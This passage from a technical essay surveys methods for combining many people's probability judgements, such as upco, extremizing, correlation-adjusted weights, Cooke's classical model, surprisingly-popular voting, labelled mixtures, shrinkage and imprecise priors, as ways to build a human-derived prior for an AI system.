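Upco can also overshoot when people apply it to the outcome they are predicting instead of the underlying unknown. Neyman considers a coin whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Two people each see one flip land heads, and each now gives heads a probability of 2/3 on tomorrow's flip. The right combined probability is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 3/4 if they saw different flips. Applying upco directly to tomorrow's flip multiplies 2:1 by 2:1 and gives 4/5. This is too high even for different flips, because the two observed flips are independent given the coin's bias, but not given how tomorrow's flip lands. In that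 case, multiplying the two people's probabilities for each possible bias, and then computing the chance of heads, gives the correct 3/4.

The stronger claims for upco therefore concern opinions about chances. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) discusses Dietrich's result that, for such opinions, upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, recommend upco as a stand-in for full supra-Bayesian updating when someone can't do the full calculation. A prior for an AI system would include many hypotheses about chances, that is, about how often something happens. It would also include hypotheses about single facts, for which people's evidence may be related in ways the hypotheses don't describe.

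### Pushing averages outward

People's evidence usually overlaps partly, so the best combined probability tends to lie between the average and the full product. A common compromise, called extremizing, is to average first and then push the result away from the prior. In the usual version, the combiner takes the logarithmic pool and multiplies its log-odds relative to the prior by a factor greater than one.

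Neyman cites a 2014 finding by Satopää and colleagues that giving each of m forecasters a weight of 2/m performed well on real data. These weights sum to two, so the extremizing factor is two. If the prior is 0.5 and everybody says 0.8, the result is about 0.94, however many people there are. Sevilla also found in 2021 that extremizing improved combined forecasts, and Neyman describes the logarithmic pool followed by extremizing as a state-of-the-art method.

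The factor doesn't necessarily suit other crowds. The language models in Douven's test were already overconfident on average, so pushing their average closer to the extremes would have made it worse.

The result also depends on which probability the forecast is pushed away from. Suppose an event happens 5% of the time and forecasters with specific information about today put it at 20%. With a factor of two, pushing away from 50% lowers the forecast to 6%, while pushing away from the 5% base rate raises it to 54%. Many forecasting questions have no obvious base rate, and 50% is then a convenient starting point with little justification. The problem is worse for a learned human prior, because nearly every hypothesis has a tiny probability. Pushing away from 50% would shrink all of these probabilities, even for hypotheses that people have found surprising evidence for.

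### How many independent people a crowd is worth

With many raters, treating their evidence as independent produces absurd results. Suppose 1,000 raters with a uniform shared prior are almost evenly split, with 501 holding A's opinion about the infection and 499 holding B's. The multiplicative pool makes surfaces 256 times as probable as air, because everyone cancels out except the two extra people on A's side. Droplets, which every rater put at 0.15, end up with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

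The raters went to similar schools and read similar news, so when they are wrong they tend to be wrong together. Suppose that K people each estimate a quantity, that their errors have the same variance σ², and that any two people's errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is

σ² × [1 + (K − 1)r] ÷ K

If the errors of K people were independent, each with variance σ², the variance of their average would be σ² ÷ K. If each pair of errors has correlation r, the average is only as accurate as one from K ÷ [1 + (K − 1)r] independent people.

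| Number of people | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

If people's errors have a correlation of r, a crowd of any size counts as at most 1/r independent people. At a correlation of 0.3, a thousand people count as about 3.3, and adding another nine thousand would make almost no difference. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied such limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called them "remarkably low". Finding people who make different mistakes helps more. Two groups of 500, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each group and none between them, count as 6.6 people, about twice as many as a single group of 1,000.

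The same number appears when people give probabilities for a yes-or-no question. Neyman proves that if each person's evidence comes from a bell-shaped distribution and the prior is 0.5, the best rule adds up people's log-odds with weights that depend on how the evidence is correlated. When all K people have equally good evidence and every pair has the same correlation r, each weight is 1 ÷ [1 + (K − 1)r]. This rule is the multiplicative pool when r = 0, because every weight is 1, and it approaches the logarithmic pool as r approaches 1, because every weight approaches 1/K. The weights of 2/m that Satopää and colleagues used, where m is the number of people, correspond to a correlation of about one half in a large group.

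Applying the weights for r = 0.3 to the 1,000 raters makes the result reasonable again. Surfaces are only 1.02 times as probable as air, and droplets have a probability of about 0.16.

When agents' evidence overlaps unequally, some of the best weights can be negative. In an example from Koliander and colleagues, three agents estimate the same quantity. All three have seen the same four observations. Two of them have also seen four private observations each, and the third has seen only one. The best weights are 5/7 for each of the well-informed agents and −1/7 for the third. The third agent's weight is negative, even though it knows something the others don't, because its opinion consists mostly of the shared observations, which the combiner has already counted too heavily through the other two. Subtracting a little of that opinion reduces this overcounting. The combined opinion is then worth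 about 10.7 observations, fewer than the 13 distinct ones, because some information is lost when the combiner sees only the agents' conclusions. Multiplying the three opinions as if they were independent would treat them as worth 21 observations.

A negative weight on a person is hard to defend to that person. It also depends on knowing precisely how correlated people's errors are. Engineers can often measure this for sensors, but 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs, and the only direct way to observe whether two people's errors are correlated is to ask them questions with known answers.

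### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose A and B each start from a uniform prior, form their opinions separately, and then both read the report about the diners. Their updated probabilities are (0.444, 0.333, 0.222) and (0.007, 0.085, 0.908). Multiplying these probabilities counts the report twice. To count it once, the combiner has to multiply the opinions A and B held before reading it and then update the result on the report.

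| | Surfaces | Droplets | Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 0.390 | 0.220 | 0.390 |
| Report counted once | 0.089 | 0.200 | 0.711 |
| Report counted twice | 0.014 | 0.122 | 0.865 |
| Report counted three times | 0.002 | 0.066 | 0.933 |

The last row shows what happens if the report is also in the dataset from which the AI system learns.

With a logarithmic pool, the system would count a news report at most twice, however many raters had read it. A multiplicative pool counts the report once for each rater who read it, so if 1,000 raters have read the same report, the pool treats it as 1,000 separate reports that agree.

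To make the correction, the combiner treats whatever everyone has seen as part of the shared prior and divides it out. This is easy to write down but hard to apply, because nobody has recorded the decades of experience behind a human prior. Raters who find it absurd to identify huskies by white pixels have all learned that from years of looking at dogs and pictures. If the dataset contains millions of photographs of dogs, it repeats much of that evidence. The repetition is harmless here because the raters are right. It does more damage when many people have picked up the same mistake from a source that is also in the data. The system's prior and data would then agree closely, and the system would become confident for no good reason.

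### Where the combiner's prior comes from

The supra-Bayesian approach requires the combiner to start with a prior over the hypotheses before hearing from anyone, as well as a probability for every possible set of reports under each hypothesis. Dietrich and List call the approach very natural from a strictly Bayesian point of view, perhaps even rationally required. But they find it unclear where such a rich model would come from in practice, or how a group could agree on one. This objection is stronger for a learned human prior, because Christiano wanted people's judgement to replace the preferences built into a machine, and this method brings back the prior of whoever designed the pool.

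One answer is to start from a uniform prior, on the grounds that the combiner knows nothing yet. Dietrich and List consider this plausible only when people share no background information, which is rarely the case. The result also depends on how someone divides up the hypotheses. A uniform prior gives droplets a probability of 1/3 if the list has three transmission routes, but 1/2 if it splits droplets into those from coughing and those from speech.

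Upco has this problem too, even though it has no outside combiner. Each member of a group starts with their own opinion and multiplies in everyone else's, so they all arrive at the same product. Because this product isn't divided by anything, it equals the multiplicative pool for a uniform shared prior, so the rule still contains a prior that nobody chose.

Dietrich and List suggest building the group's prior from the priors its members held before they received their private evidence. Even where those priors differ, they presumably rested on common background information, so the combiner can merge them with a logarithmic pool and then multiply in each person's evidence. This removes the need for an outsider's opinion, but it requires each person's probabilities from both before and after the private evidence. A facilitator could obtain both in a study where the organisers hand out the evidence,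 but adults who have held an opinion for twenty years can't say what they would have thought without the experiences behind it.

According to Valsecchi, Genest and Schervish studied a combiner who is willing to specify only some features of how an expert's reports relate to the event. They found that a formula is guaranteed to fit some complete and consistent model, whatever the unspecified parts look like, only if the combiner's new probability is a linear function of the expert's. So a supra-Bayesian who knows little about an expert may end up with something like a linear pool.

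When people's errors are correlated, the combiner's prior can keep a large influence on the final answer however many people report. Suppose that prior is as precise as one person's estimate. With 1,000 independent estimates, it contributes about 0.1% of the final answer. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 estimates carry only as much information as 3.3 independent ones, and the prior contributes 23%. Recruiting more people from the same population would not reduce that share below about 23%, so the designers' assumptions would have nearly a third as much influence as all the reports combined.

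The likelihoods are easier to improve than the prior, because the combiner can learn from past reports how a person's beliefs relate to the truth. If B assigned a probability of 0.8 to each of a hundred past hypotheses and sixty were true, the combiner has a reasonable idea of how to interpret another 0.8 from B, at least on similar questions. No such record exists for hypotheses that nobody can ever check, so the combiner has to assume that people are about as reliable on those as they were on questions with known answers.

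## How much weight each person gets

A person's record on questions with known answers gives some idea of how far to trust them on new ones. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, turned this idea into a procedure for setting weights, usually called the classical model. Williams and colleagues compared this method with SHELF.

### Cooke's classical model

The experts answer the main questions along with about ten seed questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. One seed question in a World Health Organization study was how many confirmed cases of campylobacteriosis per 100,000 people the European Union would report for 2012 (Hald, Aspinall and colleagues, 2016, *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*). A good expert should be able to give a fairly narrow range that contains the figure, even without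 knowing it exactly.

For each question, the expert states a 5% quantile, a median and a 95% quantile. These three values divide the possible answers into four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true answers fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins, and 5% in the highest.

The calibration score measures how far the actual shares s depart from these ideal shares p. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, give the formula. The first step is to compute

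I(s, p) = Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ ÷ pⱼ)

where the sum runs over the four bins. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero when the shares match exactly. With n independent seed questions and a perfectly calibrated expert, 2n × I(s, p) roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability that such a variable would be at least as large as the value observed. In other words, it is a p-value: the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly through bad luck.

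The table shows some scores for 20 seed questions.

| True answers in each bin, from lowest to highest | Inside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 18 of 20 | 1.00 |
| 2, 8, 9, 1 | 17 of 20 | 0.83 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 16 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 14 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12 of 20 | 0.006 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 of 20 | 0.0001 |

In the second row, the shares are 0.10, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.05, so I is 0.022 and 2n × I is 0.89, a value that would often occur by chance. In the last row, I is 0.511 and 2n × I is 20.4, which would almost never occur by chance. The score falls quickly between these rows, dropping by a factor of about 17 when the number of answers inside the range goes from 14 to 12.

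An expert could avoid bad scores by giving enormous ranges. If all 20 answers fell in the two middle bins, ten in each, the score would still be 0.24. The information score is meant to discourage this by measuring how concentrated the expert's distribution is, compared with a uniform distribution over a range a little wider than everyone's answers. Suppose that wider range runs from 0 to 100. Quantiles of 20, 30 and 40 have an information score of 1.16, and quantiles of 25, 30 and 35 have a score of 1.77, so halving the width of the expert's range raises the score by only about half.

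An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, except that an expert whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight. The organisers choose the cut-off that gives the pooled distribution the best combined score on the seed questions, and use the weights in a linear pool. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) notes that under this scheme experts maximise their expected score in the long run only by stating what they believe.

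Calibration scores largely decide the weights because they vary much more than information scores do. Suppose the expert in the last row of the table has an information score of 1.77 and the one in the second row has 1.16. The second-row expert still gets about 4,000 times the other's weight. This is deliberate, since Cooke doesn't want confidence to make up for being wrong.

### Where the weight ends up

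One or two people often hold nearly all the weight. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, Bui, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues (2024) asked nine Dutch surgeons and surgical residents how likely various frail patients were to die within 30 days of a hip operation. On the 14 seed questions, two residents scored 0.53 and 0.32, and nobody else scored above 0.05. Those two got 93% of the weight.

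For the patient at highest risk, the pooled probability of death was 51% with these weights and 63% with equal weights. Bui and colleagues suspect that even the higher figure is too low. The seed questions were about groups of patients whose death rates ranged from 3.9% to 33.2%, so a good score on them did not show that somebody could judge the risk of death for the sickest patients. A learned human prior could have the same problem, because the weights would be based on seed questions with checkable answers but applied to many questions whose answers nobody can check.

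*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2022) used Cooke's weights to build a prior for a Bayesian model of steel flows in the United States. Eight experts answered nine seed questions, and their weights ranged from less than 0.001 to 0.299. The expert with the largest weight said, apparently by mistake, that less than half of the country's pig iron goes into basic oxygen furnaces, while the other seven all said that most of it does. The pooled prior was nearly flat, though one year of data was enough to correct it. Dong and colleagues suggest giving each expert separate weights for different areas, which would require more seed questions in each.

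Luck also affects the weights. The calibration score is a p-value, so the scores of perfectly calibrated experts are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. Half the time, one of two such experts will score more than twice as high as the other. Nane and Cooke also concede that the chi-squared approximation is poor with few seed questions, and that the score can detect only large differences between experts, though they say such differences usually exist.

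Nane and Cooke defend their score against the more familiar Brier score with an example about rain. Two forecasters each make 1,000 forecasts, spread evenly over probabilities from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days given a forecast below 50% and on 99% of the days given a forecast above 50%. The second forecaster's Brier score is nearly twice as good (0.18 against 0.34, where lower is better), although the stated probabilities are badly wrong. Nane and Cooke conclude that the Brier score is unsuitable for weighting experts. But the second forecaster almost always knows whether it will rain. A supra-Bayesian with a record of these forecasts would much prefer the second forecaster, because they could easily correct the stated probabilities but couldn't supply the information the first forecaster lacks.

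### Pooling distributions instead of best guesses

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) provides the main evidence for the classical model. It covers 49 studies conducted since 2006, in which 530 experts gave distributions for 580 quantities with known values. The baseline was the plain average of the experts' medians, which is roughly what people compute when they ask only for best guesses. On average, its error was 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool's median and 1.46 times that of the equal-weight pool's median.

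Cooke and colleagues call these improvements of 65% and 46%, which are reductions in error of about 39% and 32%. Most of the gain comes from pooling whole distributions and then taking the median. Switching from equal weights to performance weights reduces the remaining error by only about 12%, and the weights were tested on the same questions used to set them.

An example from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention shows why it matters whether we pool the distributions before or after taking medians. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella, and the answer was 200. The average of their medians was 533, because a few very high guesses pulled it up. The medians of the pooled distributions were close to 200 with either kind of weights.

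*Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) gives a general warning about averaging experts' best guesses. The errors in these guesses have fat tails, so enormous errors are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. The average may never settle down as guesses are added, because new extreme ones keep shifting it. Adding experts or making the panel more diverse then makes the average worse, though both changes help when experts give probability distributions. With any realistic number of raters, averages of very small probabilities could behave like averages of best guesses, because the answers can differ by factors of thousands.

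Averaging all the quantiles, not just the medians, causes a different problem. Suppose one expert's 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. Averaging their quantiles gives a range from 5 to 6, where neither expert expects the answer to be. Averaging their probabilities, as the linear pool does, spreads the distribution over both ranges. Lichtendahl and colleagues have recommended averaging quantiles, and a large US collection of COVID-19 forecasts adopted this method.

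Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves that the variance of a quantile average is never larger than the average of the experts' variances, and doesn't depend at all on how far apart their distributions lie. The 49 panels show what this costs:

| Way of combining | Average calibration score | Average information score | Panels with a calibration score below 0.05 |
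|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, performance weights | 0.54 | 1.01 | 3 |
| Probabilities, equal weights | 0.31 | 0.49 | 2 |
| Quantiles, equal weights | 0.16 | 1.03 | 28 |

Cooke did not test the logarithmic pool on these panels, but it may well have a similar weakness. If the distributions of the two experts who expected outbreaks of 20 and 40 cases are bell curves, the logarithmic pool and the quantile average give the same curve, with a standard deviation of 10, compared with about 14 for the linear pool. If experts are overconfident, as most are in these data, a rule that ignores how far apart their estimates are does not correct for it.

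### The case for equal weights

Performance weights have an unfair advantage in that table, because Cooke chose them to do well on the same seed questions. To remove this advantage, Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80% of each panel's seed questions and tested them on the rest. They averaged the results over every possible way to choose the 80%, which for ten seed questions means 45 ways to choose eight.

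Performance weights had the better combined score in 42 of the 49 studies, and their score was on average 1.63 times that of equal weights. They did best when a single expert was good enough to receive all the weight. But their advantage came from narrower distributions. On the held-back questions, the average calibration score was 0.54 for equal weights and 0.43 for performance weights. Both are respectable, since a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. Whether the narrower distributions justify the lower calibration score depends on how much someone values a narrow answer.

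The weights were unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, so there were 560 ways to leave out three questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these cases. Seven of the eight had a weight of zero in some cases and one in others, so the choice of which three questions to leave out could decide whether one person determined the whole answer or had no influence on it. Cooke and colleagues accept that their results support the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

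Wilson, Farrow and Winkler, among others, have asked whether good scores reflect a lasting ability. An expert may have been tired, or lucky with the choice of questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If differences between experts were only noise, the real panel's average calibration score should have been in the top 5% of the shuffled scores in two or three of the 49 studies, but this happened in 20. Luck alone could not plausibly explain this result, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that it might explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of the studies.

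They also argue that equal weights can be as good as performance weights only if experts don't really differ. This doesn't follow, because equal weights could still do better if ten questions measure the differences too poorly to be useful. The shuffled panels also reproduced the worst scores less well than the best ones, which suggests that the evidence is stronger for leaving out consistently bad experts than for choosing a single best one.

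Even a good set of weights can't correct an error that everyone shares. For each answer in the ice sheet study, Nane and Cooke recorded how far up the expert's distribution the truth fell. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation and differences between experts less than 2%. On some questions nearly everybody was too low, and on others nearly everybody was too high. (The 2% understates how much the experts differed in calibration, because an overconfident expert who misses in both directions has the same average as a careful one.)

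### Seventy-two experts by telephone

The WHO study is a better guide to what might happen with many people and little supervision. Seventy-two experts around the world estimated what share of various diseases comes from food, water and other sources. They worked remotely, in five languages, with interviewers who were new to the method. Only four of the 72 (6%) had a calibration score above 0.05, compared with 29% of experts in other studies.

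According to Aspinall and colleagues, performance weights had the better combined score in 69% of the 112 distinct panels, compared with 97% of 33 earlier studies. These figures overstate how well performance weights do, because the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them. The panels also shared many members, so they aren't 112 independent tests.

Equal weights were better calibrated in a small majority of the panels, but they were less informative. Their average information score was about 0.5, compared with 1.14 for performance weights and 1.56 for the individual experts. Averaging can produce a well-calibrated pool even when every expert in it is badly calibrated. In *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*, a study of Ethiopia, Burkina Faso and Rwanda, no expert's calibration score was above 0.05, so a fixed cut-off at 0.05 would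 have excluded everyone. Yet the weighted pools scored 0.7, 0.4 and 0.7.

The WHO experts who gave the narrowest ranges tended to have the worst calibration, with a rank correlation of −0.40. Weighting people by their own confidence would therefore have favoured the poorly calibrated experts. The logarithmic pool has a similar problem, because it gives confident people more influence even when the formal weights are equal. The correlation weakened among the better-calibrated experts, so removing the worst-calibrated ones might make the logarithmic pool safer.

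### Learning weights as answers arrive

The classical model sets weights once. When there is a series of questions whose answers become known, the weights can change after each answer. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) shows how to update the weights of a logarithmic pool this way.

In this setting, an algorithm chooses the weights for each question before it receives the forecasts. Its loss on each question is −ln of the probability that the pool gave to what happened. After T questions, its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the fixed weights that turn out to be best in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per question shrinks towards zero, so the algorithm eventually does about as well per question as those weights.

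Without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee this for the logarithmic pool. Suppose there are 100 questions and two experts with equal weights. On the first question, one expert gives the true outcome a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ and the other gives it 0.5. The logarithmic pool gives it about e⁻⁵⁰, for a loss of about 50. If the second expert is perfect from then on, trusting only that expert would have given a total loss of 0.7, and the algorithm can never make up the difference. A linear pool would have given the outcome 0.25, for a loss of 1.4. For linear pools, researchers have known since the 1990s how to learn weights with very little regret, whatever the experts say.

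Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume that the experts are calibrated. A calibrated expert may know very little, but an event they give a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ practically never happens. The algorithm starts with equal weights. After each question, it moves them a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss, using smaller steps when T is larger. Expected regret then grows no faster than √T × log T. The proof still works if the experts are only roughly calibrated, provided none of them understates the probability of an outcome by more than a constant factor.

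Neyman and Roughgarden point out that neural networks are often well calibrated, so their assumption may be reasonable for a panel of AI models, but it is less reasonable for people. About three quarters of the 530 experts scored below 0.05 on Cooke's measure of calibration, and an untrained rater who carelessly enters "one in a billion" could break even the weaker condition. The guarantee also means little for a realistic number of questions, because with two experts and yes-or-no questions, the bound falls below 0.1 per question only after about a hundred billion of them. The algorithm will probably learn much faster than this worst case, but it can't learn weights from questions that are never answered.

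### When nobody knows the answer

We will never learn whether most hypotheses in a broad prior are true. One response is to give everyone equal weight, because nobody has shown they deserve more. Dietrich and List's argument that fairness can justify a linear pool fits this case well.

Equal weights also make more sense for a prior than for a final estimate, because their main drawback in Cooke's data is a wider distribution, and the AI system will update its prior on more evidence. If both pools are well calibrated, the gap of about 0.5 between their average information scores is roughly equivalent to dividing the probability of the truth by 1.7. A single report like the one about the diners, which favoured air over surfaces by a factor of eight, would more than make up for that. On questions that the data don't address, the distribution would stay wider, which may be appropriate given how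 little anyone knows about who is right.

Another option is to give more weight to people who agree with others. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, tried a method from cultural consensus theory that estimates people's competence from their agreement with one another. Across 220 people, the estimates had a correlation of 0.74 with actual accuracy. But people also agree when they share a mistake, and this method would then give the most weight to those who share it. Douven's program for combining language models did nearly the opposite, giving the largest weights to models whose errors were relatively independent.

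*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives a way to identify some cases where the majority is wrong. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes because it is the state's best-known city. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but predict that many others will say yes. "Yes" therefore gets fewer votes than the group predicted, and the method picks "no" even if most people said yes.

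McCoy and Prelec give a numerical model. Suppose the truth is either A or B, each with a prior probability of 0.5. Each person gets a clue, which points to A for 80% of people if A is true and for 70% of people if B is true. If B is true, the 70% who get the A clue each give A a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or 0.53, so the majority votes for the wrong answer. People with the A clue expect 75.3% of the group to vote for A, and people with the B clue expect 74%. The average prediction is 74.9%, but only 70% vote for A, so B is surprisingly popular. If A were true, 80% would vote for it against an average prediction of about 75%, so A would be surprisingly popular.

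People's average probability for A is 0.49 when B is true and 0.51 when A is true, so a linear pool would hardly distinguish the two cases. The predictions help because they show what people would expect to see in each case, which a supra-Bayesian would otherwise have to guess.

In tests on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3% less often than the majority answer, according to MIT. McCoy and Prelec also built a statistical model that gives each answer a probability, which a prior would need. Over 490 questions, the model made 27% fewer errors than majority voting. Over the 210 questions for which people had stated their confidence, it made 20% fewer errors than a linear pool. When they removed people's predictions of how others would answer, the model's results were almost identical to those of a majority vote.

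All these tests used questions with known answers, and the method depends on strong assumptions. People must agree on how likely each clue is if a given answer is true, and they must predict one another's answers reasonably well. If everybody predicts an even split on every question, the predictions add no information.

Fringe beliefs could be a particular problem for a broad prior. Suppose 3% of people believe in some conspiracy, the believers predict that 20% of people will agree with them, and everyone else predicts 1%. The average prediction is about 1.6%, below the actual 3%, so the conspiracy is surprisingly popular. Like the people who know about Harrisburg, the believers know they are a minority, and the votes and predictions alone can't show which group has better information.

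## Keeping disagreement in the prior: labelled mixtures, layered models and sets

When nobody can tell which group is better informed, an AI system can keep the groups' opinions separate and use later evidence to decide between them. It can't do this if it keeps only a single pooled number. With equal weights, two people's linear and logarithmic pools are both 0.5 whether each gives an event a probability of 0.5 or one says 0.1 and the other says 0.9.

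Suppose the numbers are opinions about how often a treatment works, and it works on the first patient. Two people who are sure the rate is 0.5 will expect 0.5 for the second patient. But if the rate is either 0.1 or 0.9, with even chances beforehand, the first success makes 0.9 nine times as likely as 0.1, and the probability of a second success is 0.82. Someone who kept only the pooled 0.5 couldn't calculate the 0.82.

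### Labelled mixtures

A labelled mixture adds one more unknown to the prior, namely whose view is right. If wᵢ is the probability that person i is right, the joint prior is

P(h, i) = wᵢ × Pᵢ(h)

and Bayes' rule updates the hypotheses and the labels together. After three successes in a row, the person who said 0.9 has 99.9% of the weight.

Summing the joint prior over people gives the linear pool. If everyone shares the same likelihoods, the joint prior and the linear pool also agree after updating. The weights Raiffa calculated for the linear pool after the report about the diners, about 0.20 for A and 0.80 for B, are the label's updated probabilities.

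The label is more useful when people also disagree about likelihoods, because it lets the system update each person's prior with that person's own likelihoods. Suppose again that A suspects shared serving spoons and gives the report a likelihood of 0.8 under surfaces, while B gives it 0.1. Before seeing the report, A gave it an overall probability of 0.74 and B gave it 0.705, so their weights barely change. The updated mixture gives 0.446 to surfaces, 0.083 to droplets and 0.471 to air. Unlike the logarithmic pool, the labelled mixture doesn't penalise surfaces just because A and B disagree about what that hypothesis predicts.

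Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) state in *Every pooling rule has its world* that averaging is correct if an unobserved variable selects which of several sources applies. If the sources hold independent evidence about the same case, they should be combined with a multiplicative pool rather than averaging.

Human experts rarely fit the labelled mixture exactly. A may be right about door handles and wrong about everything else, or both A and B may be wrong, in which case the weight goes to whoever is less wrong. A single label also covers every subject, which is why B's one-point lead on 1,000 settled questions gave B nearly all the weight on a question the data didn't address. The designers could use a separate label for each subject, so that accuracy on dog breeds wouldn't increase anyone's weight on infections, but there would then be less evidence for each label.

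The weights of a logarithmic pool can also be treated as unknown. *Combining probability distributions* (De Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2015) gives them a prior distribution because the pooled result depends so heavily on them.

### Layered models and shrinkage

With thousands of raters who each answer a few questions, the system can't learn much about any one person. A layered model, which statisticians call hierarchical, sorts people into groups and assumes that the groups have something in common. Suppose the groups are professions, and each rater's answer is the log-odds they give to some hypothesis. The model is

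answer = common value + group's departure + individual variation

The departures vary between groups with variance τ², and individuals vary within a group with variance σ². If n people from a group answer, their average has a sampling variance of σ²/n. With bell-shaped distributions and a known common value, the best estimate of the group's departure is

[τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/n)] × (group's average − common value)

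The fraction in brackets is always below one, so the estimate is closer to the common value than the group's raw average is. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If the between-group variance is 1 and the within-group variance is 4, the estimate for a group with 4 respondents keeps 1/(1 + 1), or half, of the group's observed departure from the common value. With 100 respondents, it keeps 1/(1 + 0.04), or about 96%.

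If the common value is 0 on the log-odds scale (a probability of 0.5) and a group's respondents average 2 (a probability of 0.88), the model's estimate for the group is a probability of 0.73 with 4 respondents and 0.87 with 100. The uncertainty in these estimates, as a standard deviation in log-odds, is 0.71 with 4 respondents and 0.20 with 100. A group that nobody has surveyed gets the common value, with a standard deviation of 1.

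Shrinkage protects the prior against four people who happened to give odd answers. It also halves the departure of a small group that really does see things differently, until more of its members answer. The amount of shrinkage depends on τ², which is hard to estimate from a handful of groups. If τ² were 0.1 instead of 1, the group of 4 would keep only 9% of its departure and the group of 100 would keep 71%.

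The share that a group keeps depends on how precisely the survey has measured its opinion, not on whether the opinion is true. A group of a hundred people who all make the same mistake keeps 96% of it. It can also be a poor assumption that departures follow a bell-shaped distribution. If the groups form two camps, at 0.1 and 0.9, the model pulls both towards a middle position that neither holds. A labelled mixture of the two camps, with a layered model inside each, would then be better.

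### Sets of priors

Labelled mixtures and layered models both need weights or variances, and both still give each hypothesis a single probability. A set of priors keeps several distributions without weighting them. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed this in the 1980s as an account of consensus, and Stewart and Ojea Quintana turned it into a pooling rule in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*.

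Levi distinguished the consensus that people reach at the end of an inquiry from the one they need to begin it. Two scientists who disagree can start from the beliefs they share and suspend judgement on the rest, without assuming either side's position. Levi argued that an average of their probabilities can't serve as this starting point, because it is a third opinion that neither scientist held and no evidence supports. Suspending judgement between probabilities means treating each person's distribution as permissible. A and B can then agree that the probability of surfaces is between 0.05 and 0.80.

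The system updates every member of the set on new evidence by Bayes' rule. The last column below is for the case where investigators look for a cluster like the one among the diners and find none, so each likelihood is one minus the earlier figure.

| Hypothesis | Before | After the report | After finding no such cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surfaces | 0.05 to 0.80 | 0.007 to 0.444 | 0.153 to 0.878 |
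| Droplets | 0.15 | 0.085 to 0.333 | 0.110 to 0.305 |
| Air | 0.05 to 0.80 | 0.222 to 0.908 | 0.012 to 0.542 |

A and B agreed about droplets before the report, but disagreed by a factor of about four afterwards. Each multiplied their shared prior of 0.15 by the same likelihood, but divided by the probability they had given to the report, which was 0.18 for A and 0.705 for B. Their disagreement about surfaces and air therefore made them disagree about droplets too.

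If people also differ over likelihoods, the system can keep a set of those too. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) describes credal Bayesian deep learning, a method for neural networks that combines every prior with every likelihood. In the dispute about serving spoons, pairing each of A's and B's priors with each of their likelihoods gives four posteriors, in which the probability of surfaces ranges from 0.007 to 0.865.

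### Which requirements sets satisfy

A rule that produces a single probability distribution can't satisfy eventwise independence, preservation of unanimity and external Bayesianity together, unless one person dictates the result. Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove that a rule that produces a set of distributions can satisfy all three, once the requirements are reworded for sets. They use the convex set that contains everyone's distribution and every weighted average of those distributions.

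The range for surfaces runs from the lowest to the highest probability anyone gives surfaces, so opinions about other routes can't affect it, and eventwise independence holds. If everybody agrees, the set has one member.

External Bayesianity holds because the convex set already contains the averages with every possible weight. The order of pooling and updating matters for a linear pool because updating shifts the weights, but here that shift only leads from one member of the set to another.

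Preserving judgements of independence is harder. Bill and Sue both considered a coin unrelated to the weather, but heads was evidence against rain under the average of their opinions, and the convex set includes that average. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that the coin is still irrelevant to rain under the set as a whole, since the probability of rain ranges from 0.40 to 0.70 both before and after heads.

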